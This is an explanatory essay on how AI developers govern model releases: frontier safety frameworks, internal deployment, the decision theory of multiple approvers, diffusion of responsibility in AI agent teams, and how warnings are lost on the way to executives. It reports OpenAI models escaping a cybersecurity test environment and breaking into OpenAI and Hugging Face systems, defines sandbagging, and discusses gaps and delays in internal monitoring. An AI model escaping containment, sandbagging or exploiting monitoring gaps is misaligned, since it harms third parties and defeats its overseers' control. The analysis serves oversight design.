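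OpenAI could fairly reply that it had specified the safeguards in August and only published them elsewhere. It also made sacrifices, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Still, it was writing the standard when it already had the model and a launch was approaching, a situation that writing the standard in advance should prevent.

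### Anthropic's reports on a schedule

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2. The October 2024 version introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which OpenAI later adopted. Since February 2026, Anthropic's main document has instead been the Risk Report, which covers many models at once and appears every three to six months.

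Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. They must include the internal feedback, so the overseers see the criticism as well as the conclusion. This protection is useful, but it comes after the decision. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose. In April 2026, the Trust also gained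 the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, version history).

Anthropic does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto that no adviser at OpenAI has. The same officer also interprets the policy and can propose changes to it, though the board must approve any changes in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, both on releases and on changes to version 2.

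Between scheduled reports, if Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and release decisions during this period. Anthropic itself judges whether a model is significantly more capable and whether a decision is relevant, and so whether each rule applies.

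A written procedure makes some lapses easier to find. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The delay broke a clear rule but probably changed nothing. The weak evaluations were more serious because they made it more likely that testing would miss something a model could do, and checking only whether each step had taken place would not have revealed the weakness.

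### Google DeepMind and the three routes compared

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Evaluators run early-warning tests designed to trigger an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model does reach one, the laboratory prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before release. The previous version gave three councils as examples of such bodies, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Outsiders can therefore tell that a committee decides, but not which committee will review a particular model or how its members vote.

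METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature that developers' policies share. Accountability here means internal and external oversight of how a company carries out its policy, and it takes quite different forms in these three cases.

| | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
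|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | Staff, with no team named; sometimes outside testers | Internal subject-matter experts; outside testers as appropriate | Internal evaluators; sometimes outside testers |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outsiders | No separate advisory body named |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
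| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Not specified; the board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards | Not specified |
| What is recorded | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, advisers' decision and reasoning | Risk Report, internal feedback, existence of each redaction | Test results and safety case |

Where the power to reverse a release is "not specified" in a safety framework, a board can normally still overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But directors who rely on these general powers must first decide that the matter is serious enough to use them, whereas a named power to reverse a release makes intervening an ordinary part of their job.

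### Dangers that are not on the list

A developer can follow all these steps and still overlook a danger, because the steps begin only when something on a list occurs. OpenAI's list has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI adds a category only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

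Because a danger must be "measurable" to have a threshold, one that nobody yet knows how to test for cannot have one, so the least understood dangers get the least formal scrutiny. OpenAI partly compensates with a second list of abilities to research, including sandbagging, which means performing worse in a safety test than in real use. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a better way to test it or to assume a cautiously high estimate of its ability.

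OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported at the time. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that investigations of influence operations and rules against political misuse would handle it better. This argument is reasonable, since a campaign may do its damage through thousands of individually harmless messages, and a test before release would be unlikely to predict that damage. But the removal means that a model can become much more persuasive without triggering any step in version 2.

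The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation again. OpenAI describes its approach to the subject as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release. The new document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm than Version 2. Version 2 requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new document requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 200 people in a single incident would therefore pose a severe risk under the new document but not under Version 2.

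### Internal deployment

Most formal steps come before public release, but the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During internal use, staff may find problems that tests miss and report them before any customer is affected, but the model can also access the company's own code and computers.

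Anthropic's current policy covers internal models if the company determines that they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. At a minimum, this includes any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. If staff started using a model on day 1 and the company made its determination on day 20, the analysis would be due on day 50. If the model launched publicly on day 42, the period of purely internal use would end before the analysis was due.

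A later Risk Report must explain how the company made such decisions between reports and whether they still look reasonable. Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. This review could therefore come about seven months after the model went into use, too late to prevent harm from the original decision, though it can improve the next one.

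OpenAI's rules for internal use also have gaps, but different ones. Version 2 covers significant internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier of ability. A model at the High level for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Version 2 doesn't explicitly require these safeguards at the High levels for biology and self-improvement, although a model at any High level needs a report on misalignment if it can also pursue long tasks without direction. The gap for self-improvement is surprising, since a model that speeds up AI research will do much of its work inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still describes version 2 as much better than its predecessor on misalignment during internal deployment.

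In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. For Mythos Preview, this wait would have covered at most a third of the period of internal use. Both changes treat the start of internal work as a separate decision. A developer that expects its models to do much of its research should probably require the same approval for that decision as for a release.

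### The Hugging Face incident and what OpenAI monitored

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm came from the testing that should inform release decisions, rather than from a faulty release decision.

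The testing stage is easy to overlook in a procedure built around releases. Testers weaken a model's safeguards to find out what an attacker could achieve, as they had in this case. The model is then at its most dangerous before the Safety Advisory Group has received a Capabilities Report about it. Version 2 requires security controls while High models are being developed, but the main sequence of reports and recommendations starts with the test results and does not include a decision on whether to run the tests.

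OpenAI monitored some of its internal work before July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated on the internal deployment of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. It considered these the riskiest activities because they could combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. The cybersecurity evaluations fell outside both priority groups, although they too combined advanced models with tools. Because the test environment's isolation also failed, broader monitoring might not have prevented the escape, but it would have given staff a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

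A developer can rank its activities correctly by risk and still leave most of the danger uncovered if it monitors only the riskiest ones. Suppose it has 100 risky workloads, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, and 2,000 ordinary ones, each with a 0.1 percent chance. It should expect one incident a year from the risky group and two from the ordinary group, so monitoring only the risky group leaves two-thirds of the expected incidents unwatched. Concentrating on the riskiest work is sensible when monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If all workloads use the same amount of computing power, monitoring the ordinary group costs ten times as much per expected incident as monitoring the risky group. That may still be cheap compared with a break-in at another company.

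After the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. This reversed the previous default, so activities that nobody had thought about were now stopped instead of allowed.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring requirements. For models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models, they now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, they cover all use with tools. Detectors inside the model pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue,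 but a dangerous run could still last about an hour.

The new rule is also a list, and it excludes weaker models and work without tools. But those limits depend on facts that are fairly easy to check, such as whether a run uses tools, so the rule depends less on somebody's estimate of how risky a workload is. By September 28, OpenAI was going further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said that it was working on a framework for this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A formal approval at each of those stages would close much of the gap in version 2, provided that the evaluations count as a stage that needs approval.

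### Leaving the decision to one person

One serious argument for OpenAI's arrangement is speed, since someone who can approve a release quickly can also stop one quickly. In August, the company announced its restrictions on Astra within a day of the finding that prompted them. A committee that had to assemble and agree might have taken a week, during which the work would have continued.

Giving the decision to one person also makes responsibility clear. If a release goes badly, the board knows whose judgement to question, while each member of a committee can claim to have relied on the others. One person can also weigh everything at stake, including benefits and drawbacks that a group of safety specialists might neglect.

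That clarity is weaker in practice than on paper. Version 2 lets the chief executive designate anyone else to decide, including a head of product who is responsible for delivering a launch. Accountability also depends on someone discovering the mistake.

The main objection is that the chief executive shares the company's interest in release. The advisers could correct for this, but the same leadership appointed them, and they may soften a recommendation they expect it to reject. Even advisers who are not timid may favor release, because a leader who sincerely thinks excessive caution is a fault will tend to appoint people who agree.

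OpenAI could reduce this danger while keeping its speed and its single decider. It could require leadership to send the board's committee the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and a written reply before any release that departs from that recommendation. The committee would not need a veto. The chief executive would have a reason to take the advice seriously, having to explain the disagreement to people who can reverse the decision, and the board would learn of the dispute while a reversal could still prevent the harm.

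## How the number and arrangement of approvals change the errors made

A company that lets one person approve a release will make different errors from a company that requires two signatures or a committee vote, even if everyone involved is equally able and honest. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which examines how individual mistakes combine when everybody sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. They compared two extremes, a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a polyarchy, where it goes ahead as soon as any one decision-maker approves it. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which can require any number of votes in between.

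The theory is about investments, but it also applies to releases. Accepting a bad project corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a good one to a false alarm.

### All, any or most

Let *p* be the probability that one reviewer passes a particular kind of model, and suppose for now that reviewers err independently.

- If all *n* reviewers must approve, the model passes with probability *p*ⁿ.
- If any one approval is enough, the model fails only when all *n* reviewers reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
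- If two of three must approve, the model passes when all three approve (*p*³) or when exactly one dissents. There are three possible dissenters, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The total is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

In this example, each reviewer has the same error rates as the test in the earlier example, passing 20 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of acceptable ones. As before, 5 percent of models are dangerous, and the loss is 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm. When two reviewers must both approve a model, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of dangerous models and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of acceptable ones pass. The expected loss per model is 0.05 × 0.04 × 100 from misses plus 0.95 × 0.19 × 5 from false alarms, or about 1.10. The other rows are calculated the same way.

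| Approvals needed | Dangerous models passed | Acceptable models passed | Loss from misses | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Either of two | 36% | 99% | 1.80 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Both of two | 4% | 81% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.04 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
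| All four | 0.16% | 65.6% | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A company can end up with an "either of two" rule by accident, though hardly anyone would write one into a procedure for dangerous products. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 draft of the earlier article, a project rejected by one firm goes to another, which may still accept it. The same thing happens when a product team is turned down by one reviewer and then finds a more agreeable one. Under this arrangement, almost twice as many dangerous models are approved as with a single reviewer.

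The majority of three does best because it is the only arrangement in the table that reduces both errors. A single wrong vote can't release a dangerous model or block an acceptable one.

### When another approval does harm

When every reviewer must approve a model, each added reviewer catches some of the dangerous models that the others passed, but fewer of these remain each time. The second reviewer reduces the loss from misses by 0.80 and increases the loss from false alarms by 0.43. For the third, these figures are 0.16 and about 0.38, and for the fourth, 0.03 and 0.35. With four reviewers, the company rejects over a third of its acceptable models, and its total loss is higher than with one reviewer.

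Sah and Stiglitz derive a formula for the best number of required approvals. If *p*_D and *p*_A are the shares of dangerous and acceptable models that one reviewer passes, and reviews cost nothing, the formula is

*n* = ln(β × ln *p*_D / ln *p*_A) / ln(*p*_A / *p*_D).

Here β is the expected loss from releasing everything divided by the expected loss from withholding everything, which is 5/4.75, or 1.05. The best number of reviewers is about 1.85, so a company that requires unanimity should have two.

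The 4.8 percent threshold for withholding a model explains the pattern. If two reviewers disagree about a model, the probability that it is dangerous is 8.6 percent, so a single objection should stop the release. If two out of three approve, that probability is 2 percent, so the release should go ahead. If three out of four approve, it is under 0.5 percent, so a rule requiring all four to approve blocks models that are more than 99.5 percent likely to be acceptable.

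This argument assumes that all reviewers are equally able, so it does not apply to all vetoes. Suppose the dissenter among three reviewers is a weapons specialist who passes only 5 percent of dangerous models and 98 percent of acceptable ones. If the specialist objects and the other two approve, the probability of danger is 11 percent, and the company should withhold the model. This result depends heavily on the specialist's low rate of false alarms. If the specialist caught just as many dangerous models but objected to 10 percent of acceptable ones instead of 2 percent, the probability of danger would be 2.4 percent, and the company should release the model.

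The ranking also depends on the losses. In the example, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which is close to the ratio of about 23 above which four required approvals would beat a single reviewer. The majority of three, however, remains the best arrangement in the table until a miss is about 48 times as bad. If the loss from a miss were 1,000, requiring all three approvals would be best, with a loss of 1.69 compared with 5.33 for the majority. If both errors were equally bad, "either of two" would be best.

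Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should also require more votes when the proposals it receives are worse. If 20 percent of models were dangerous instead of 5 percent, requiring all three approvals would again be the best rule. A developer whose models are becoming more capable may therefore need to change a voting rule that used to work well.

Reviews also take time and money. If three people review each model in parallel, the company pays for three reviews. If two people review in sequence, it pays for about 1.9 on average, because the second person sees only the models that the first one passed. The majority's advantage over two required approvals disappears if each review costs more than about 0.4, or 8 percent of the cost of a false alarm. The company can avoid most of the extra cost by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which brings the average to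 2.2 reviews. But reviewing in sequence is slower, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value, for instance when competitors are racing for a patent.

### Reviewers who share a mistake

Independence means that, for a dangerous model, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Colleagues' verdicts are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict with probability *c* and otherwise judges independently. A model then gets both required approvals with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*². If *c* is 1, this equals *p*, so the second approval has no effect. If *c* is one half, 12 percent of dangerous models get through instead of 4 percent. The expected loss is then 1.29, halfway between the losses for one reviewer and for two independent ones.

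The written rule is the same whatever the value of *c*. For example, if Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release, the protection depends on whether each judges it separately, and readers can't tell from the policy's text whether they do.

Large committees do not solve this problem. In his 1785 jury theorem, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if the members of a group are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority vote is right more often than any one member and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In the example, a majority of five passes 5.8 percent of dangerous models and a majority of eleven passes 1.2 percent. But if all the members share the same judgement half the time, even a very large committee will pass at least 10 percent, because in those cases it is no better than one person.

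The theorem also implies that when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a danger is so subtle that each reviewer passes 60 percent of the models that have it, a majority of three passes 64.8 percent and a majority of five 68.3 percent. Sah and Stiglitz give a more general condition: for a very large committee to decide almost perfectly, the required share of votes must lie between the share of bad projects and the share of good projects that each member would approve. If each reviewer passes 60 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, such a committee would decide almost perfectly under a three-quarters rule but not under a simple majority. But a company facing a subtle danger probably doesn't know that its reviewers miss it most of the time.

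Reviewers who read the same report can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Suppose that for one in ten dangerous models, the testers' report contains no sign of the danger. Such a model looks acceptable to the reviewers, so each passes it 90 percent of the time. Four conscientious reviewers will all approve it about 66 percent of the time, so at least 6.6 percent of dangerous models get through, compared with 0.16 percent if the reviewers' errors were independent. Adding reviewers who read the same report would lower this figure only because they sometimes object by chance, and they would object to acceptable models just as often. A reviewer who runs a different test could find the danger.

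A company could estimate how independent its reviewers are by mixing some deliberately flawed models into their work and collecting their verdicts before they confer. If two reviewers each pass 20 of 100 flawed models and their errors are independent, both should pass about 4 of the same ones. If both pass 12 of the same ones, the second reviewer catches only 8 of the 20 that the first missed, instead of about 16. The test may make the reviewers look better than they are if the planted flaws are easy to spot.

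### Caution that accumulates and checks that disappear

The analysis so far assumes that each reviewer's error rates stay the same when the number of reviewers changes. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1986 that the arrangement of reviewers also affects the errors individuals make. People who know that others will review the same model may become stricter or more lenient, and either change can lead to mistakes.

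Excess caution can build up without anyone intending it. Contessa calls this a precautionary cascade in *On the Mitigation of Inductive Risk*. The paper's example is the hypothesis that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. Contessa assumes, for the sake of argument, that banning aluminium compounds from deodorants would cost very little, so everyone would rather accept the hypothesis wrongly than reject it wrongly. Researchers examining rabbit brain tissue therefore choose methods that tend to classify doubtful samples as abnormal. Advisers who combine the studies also lean towards caution, unaware that the researchers have already done so. The final standard for accepting the hypothesis is looser than any of them would have chosen, and it may become practically impossible to show that aluminium is safe.

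The same thing could happen with a release. Suppose the probability of danger is 2 percent on the evidence. A tester doubles it to be safe, the person who writes the summary doubles it again, and so does the adviser who reads the summary. The executive receives a figure of 16 percent and withholds the model. Each of the three wanted only one doubling, which would have given 4 percent, below the 4.8 percent threshold for withholding it. The executive might even add a further margin, not knowing that the figure already includes three.

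Contessa says cascades can occur only when many of the people involved adjust in the same direction without knowing about each other's adjustments, but doesn't measure how often cascades occur. The consequences of the possible errors need not be as unequal as in the aluminium case.

Contessa thinks it would help for everyone to declare their adjustments, but that this may not be enough, because a study involves many small choices and advisers from other specialisms would struggle to judge how each one affected the result. Contessa proposes instead that researchers from the relevant fields review the evidence together at the advisory stage and openly discuss which errors to risk. They could consult the people who did the original studies but reach their decision separately. A developer applying this would ask testers for the unadjusted figure and how they arrived at it, then add any margin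 once, at the end.

Reviewers from several fields may also notice harms that specialists overlook. Contessa's example is the weedkiller glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as probably carcinogenic in 2015. A cancer researcher can easily imagine the deaths that would follow from wrongly clearing it, but may not think of the deaths that could follow if a ban in rich countries raised food prices in poor ones. Similarly, a release panel of only safety specialists could underestimate the harm from false alarms, and a panel of only product managers could underestimate the harm from misses.

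*Mitigating epistemic risk*, a blog post on Contessa's paper, points out that such meetings are slow and expensive. Many questions don't need them, but somebody still has to decide which cases are hard enough to need one, and that decision can be wrong too. A fixed rule, such as calling a meeting whenever two reviewers disagree, would reduce the reliance on personal judgement, but it would miss cases where the reviewers agree because they share a mistake.

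A reviewer can have sensible reasons to be lenient. If the fourth of four required reviewers knows that the other three are careful and so approves everything, the company in effect requires three approvals, and its expected loss falls from 1.64 to 1.33. If a second reviewer also approves everything, the loss falls to 1.10. Sah and Stiglitz leave such behaviour out of their analysis because, they argue, the organization would do better to shrink the committee. But if the company keeps all four reviewers and each privately reasons this way, nobody checks anything and the company releases every model, with an expected loss of 5.

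A milder version, in which everyone still reviews but less carefully, is probably more common. If two required reviewers each relax enough to pass 45 percent of dangerous models, about 20 percent get past both, the same share as with one careful reviewer. If each passes half, 25 percent get through, and the company would catch more dangerous models with a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

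### What happened in mutual funds

Testing this theory on releases would require knowing which rejected models were acceptable. Stock funds are easier to test because a manager who decides against a share can later see what it earned. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) studied 609 American stock funds, which made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar describes it as the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory.

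Csaszar worked out each fund's structure from descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager, 233 had several managers who had to agree on purchases, and 52 had several managers who could each buy independently. For each fund, Csaszar listed the shares it might plausibly have bought and calculated their average return. Buying a share that then did worse than this average counted as an error of commission, which corresponds to a miss. Failing to buy a share that did at least as well as the average counted as an error of omission, which corresponds to a false alarm. Larger gains and losses counted for more. To make comparisons between funds fair, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from its list of shares.

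The results fit the theory. Funds whose managers could buy independently bought 26 stocks a quarter on average, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The first group also made more errors of commission and fewer of omission, each by roughly 0.15 to 0.18 standardized points. Funds with a single manager fell in between but did not differ significantly from funds that required agreement.

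Requiring agreement changed which mistakes the funds made, but the total error was about the same under all three structures. Missing a dollar's gain hurts a fund as much as losing a dollar, so the change hardly affected returns. It would matter a great deal to a developer for which a missed problem is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

The effects are also small. Structure and Csaszar's control variables together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either error, though share prices are so unpredictable that a large effect would have been surprising. The funds chose their own structures, so other differences between them may have contributed to the results. Where Morningstar named several managers but did not explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree, which may be wrong for some funds. Csaszar also dropped the few funds that required approval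 from more than one manager but not all, so the study can't confirm the most useful prediction in the table, that a majority vote has an advantage.

Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports a study that did find a difference in overall performance. Fund teams with more equal decision-making tended to earn higher returns and select shares better than hierarchical teams. This study compared how teams share power rather than how many members must approve a purchase, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

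### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

The fund data can't show whether people check less carefully when others are also responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. An emergency among strangers is quite unlike a scheduled review, in which each person has an assigned job.

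*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to organized technical work, but its subjects were AI agents. The experiment compared single agents with teams on several tasks. One task was to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who each wrote a part. The experimenters used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times.

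Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from its members' ability.

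Adding approvals did not reliably help. In some versions of the experiment, a reviewer had to approve each part before the coder could finish it. The experimenters tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety didn't consistently do so on the sepsis task either.

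In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. This worked on both programming tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. When teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect.

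To find out why teams did worse, the experimenters had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, and differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of that advantage. On the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. The experimenters assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the 84 percent figure doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

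The teams' choices were also not clearly worse. Catching more sepsis cases meant spending more money, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between the two as the right one. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree.

The experiment is weak evidence about people. All the agents ran on Claude models, which are trained to follow instructions closely, so an agent that stays within its assigned part may just be doing as it was told. Human reviewers can talk informally, remember the last bad release and worry about their reputations, which might make them check more carefully or make them more reluctant to object. The findings apply more directly to developers that give testing or code review to teams of agents. These developers should test the whole team, since good results from a single agent don't show that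 the team will perform well.

In the experiment, the safety lead had to examine the finished system and could change any part of it, whereas the reviewers mostly judged one part at a time and could only approve it or send it back. A company that already has several human approvers could try giving one of them the safety lead's job, which might help more than adding another approver.

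## How warnings are lost between testers and executives

Most people who approve a release never test the model themselves, so they rely on testers, and on the managers in between, to tell them what is wrong with it. The person who noticed a problem may say nothing, someone may weaken the warning by condensing it, or the reader may discount it.

### Doubts that drop out of the summary

Suppose a company will not release a model that succeeds at some dangerous task more than 30 percent of the time. A tester estimates that the true rate is between 10 and 40 percent. The tester's manager, who has twenty results to report, writes "25 percent, below the 30 percent limit". The executive gets a summary that reads "passed". Nobody has lied, and each step saves the next reader time. But if every value in the tester's range is equally likely, the true rate has a one-in-three chance of being above the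 limit.

James March and Herbert Simon's 1958 book *Organizations* uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The reader can't judge whether the conclusion is right, so they have to decide whether to trust the person who drew it. That person gains influence over the decision, whatever their formal position.

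If a second tester had narrowed the rate to between 24 and 26 percent, that result would also have been reported as "passed", but the executive should treat the two results very differently. If exceeding the limit makes a model dangerous, the probability of danger is far above the earlier 4.8 percent threshold for withholding a model in the first case and well below it in the second.

The problem grows with the number of tests. If five different tests each came out like the first one, the summary would list five passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five true rates are below the limit is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent.

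In 2014 the research institute RAND concluded that the executive summary of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had similarly left out several of the estimate's qualifiers. Doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift also reportedly tend to leave out how sure they are of a diagnosis. The next doctor may then rely too much on a shaky diagnosis and too little on a firm one.

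Testers themselves sometimes leave out their doubts. Some experts feel that stating their uncertainty would convey more precision than they have, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. A tester might omit a range such as "10 to 40 percent" because they think the range is itself only a guess. But the decision-maker then has to guess how strong the evidence is, probably with less information than the tester had.

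Even a very short summary has room for "probably passed, with a one-in-three chance that it did not". The tester could also check the final wording, since they are the most likely to notice if the one-in-three chance is missing.

### Advice from someone who wants a stricter decision

An executive may receive the full range and still not believe it. An executive who thinks the safety team always wants more caution than necessary will mentally lower the team's figures, and a team that expects this has a reason to raise them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that when a better-informed adviser and a decision-maker have different preferences and have adjusted to each other, the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

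In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Applied to a release, it assumes that a model's risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the risk and the executive does not. The executive chooses how strictly to respond, from 0 (release without extra safeguards) to 1 (no release), and wants the response to equal the risk. The adviser wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the risk. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they wanted. The executive knows the adviser's preferences but can't check anything the adviser says.

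Exact figures cannot stay credible under these conditions. If the executive believed them, an adviser who knew the risk was 0.3 would report 0.4 and get the response they wanted. The executive would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would start reporting 0.5, and so on.

Two broad messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can stay credible because the adviser wants to exaggerate slightly but can only exaggerate a lot. The executive responds to each message with the middle of its range, 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Suppose the risk is 0.25, so the adviser wants a response of 0.35. Telling the truth produces a response 0.2 too low for the adviser, and exaggerating produces one 0.3 too high, so the adviser tells the truth. If the risk is 0.35, the adviser wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, and again tells the truth.

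The boundary has to be at 0.3 because an adviser who knows that the risk is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Every boundary must leave the adviser indifferent in this way. If *x*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ and *x*ₙ₊₁ are three successive boundaries and *b* is the difference in preferences, Wolitzky derives the condition

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 2*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*.

When *b* is 0.1 and the first boundary is at 0, the next is at some value *x* and the one after that is at 2*x* + 0.4. If that last boundary is the top of the scale, 2*x* + 0.4 = 1 and *x* is 0.3. A third message would need another boundary at 3*x* + 1.2, which is above 1 for any *x* on the scale, so there is room for only two messages.

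The condition also makes each range 0.4 wider than the one below it, so the executive learns less from a cautious adviser's warnings than from the same adviser's reassurances. "Below 0.3" rules out 70 percent of the scale, while "above 0.3" rules out only 30 percent. The executive therefore responds to a model with a risk of 0.95 in the same way as to one with a risk of 0.35. If the adviser instead wants a response 0.1 lower than the executive does, as a product manager perhaps would, the boundary is at 0.7 and a warning is more informative than a reassurance. An executive should therefore take particular notice when people who want the launch are worried about it.

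Both sides lose from the distrust. The executive's average loss is 0.083 with no advice, 0.031 with the two messages and zero with the exact truth. The adviser's average loss is 0.041 with the two messages, but would be only 0.01 if the adviser could commit to reporting the exact truth. Things can also get worse, because communication can always break down completely in this model. If the executive ignores all advice, the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the executive is then right to ignore it.

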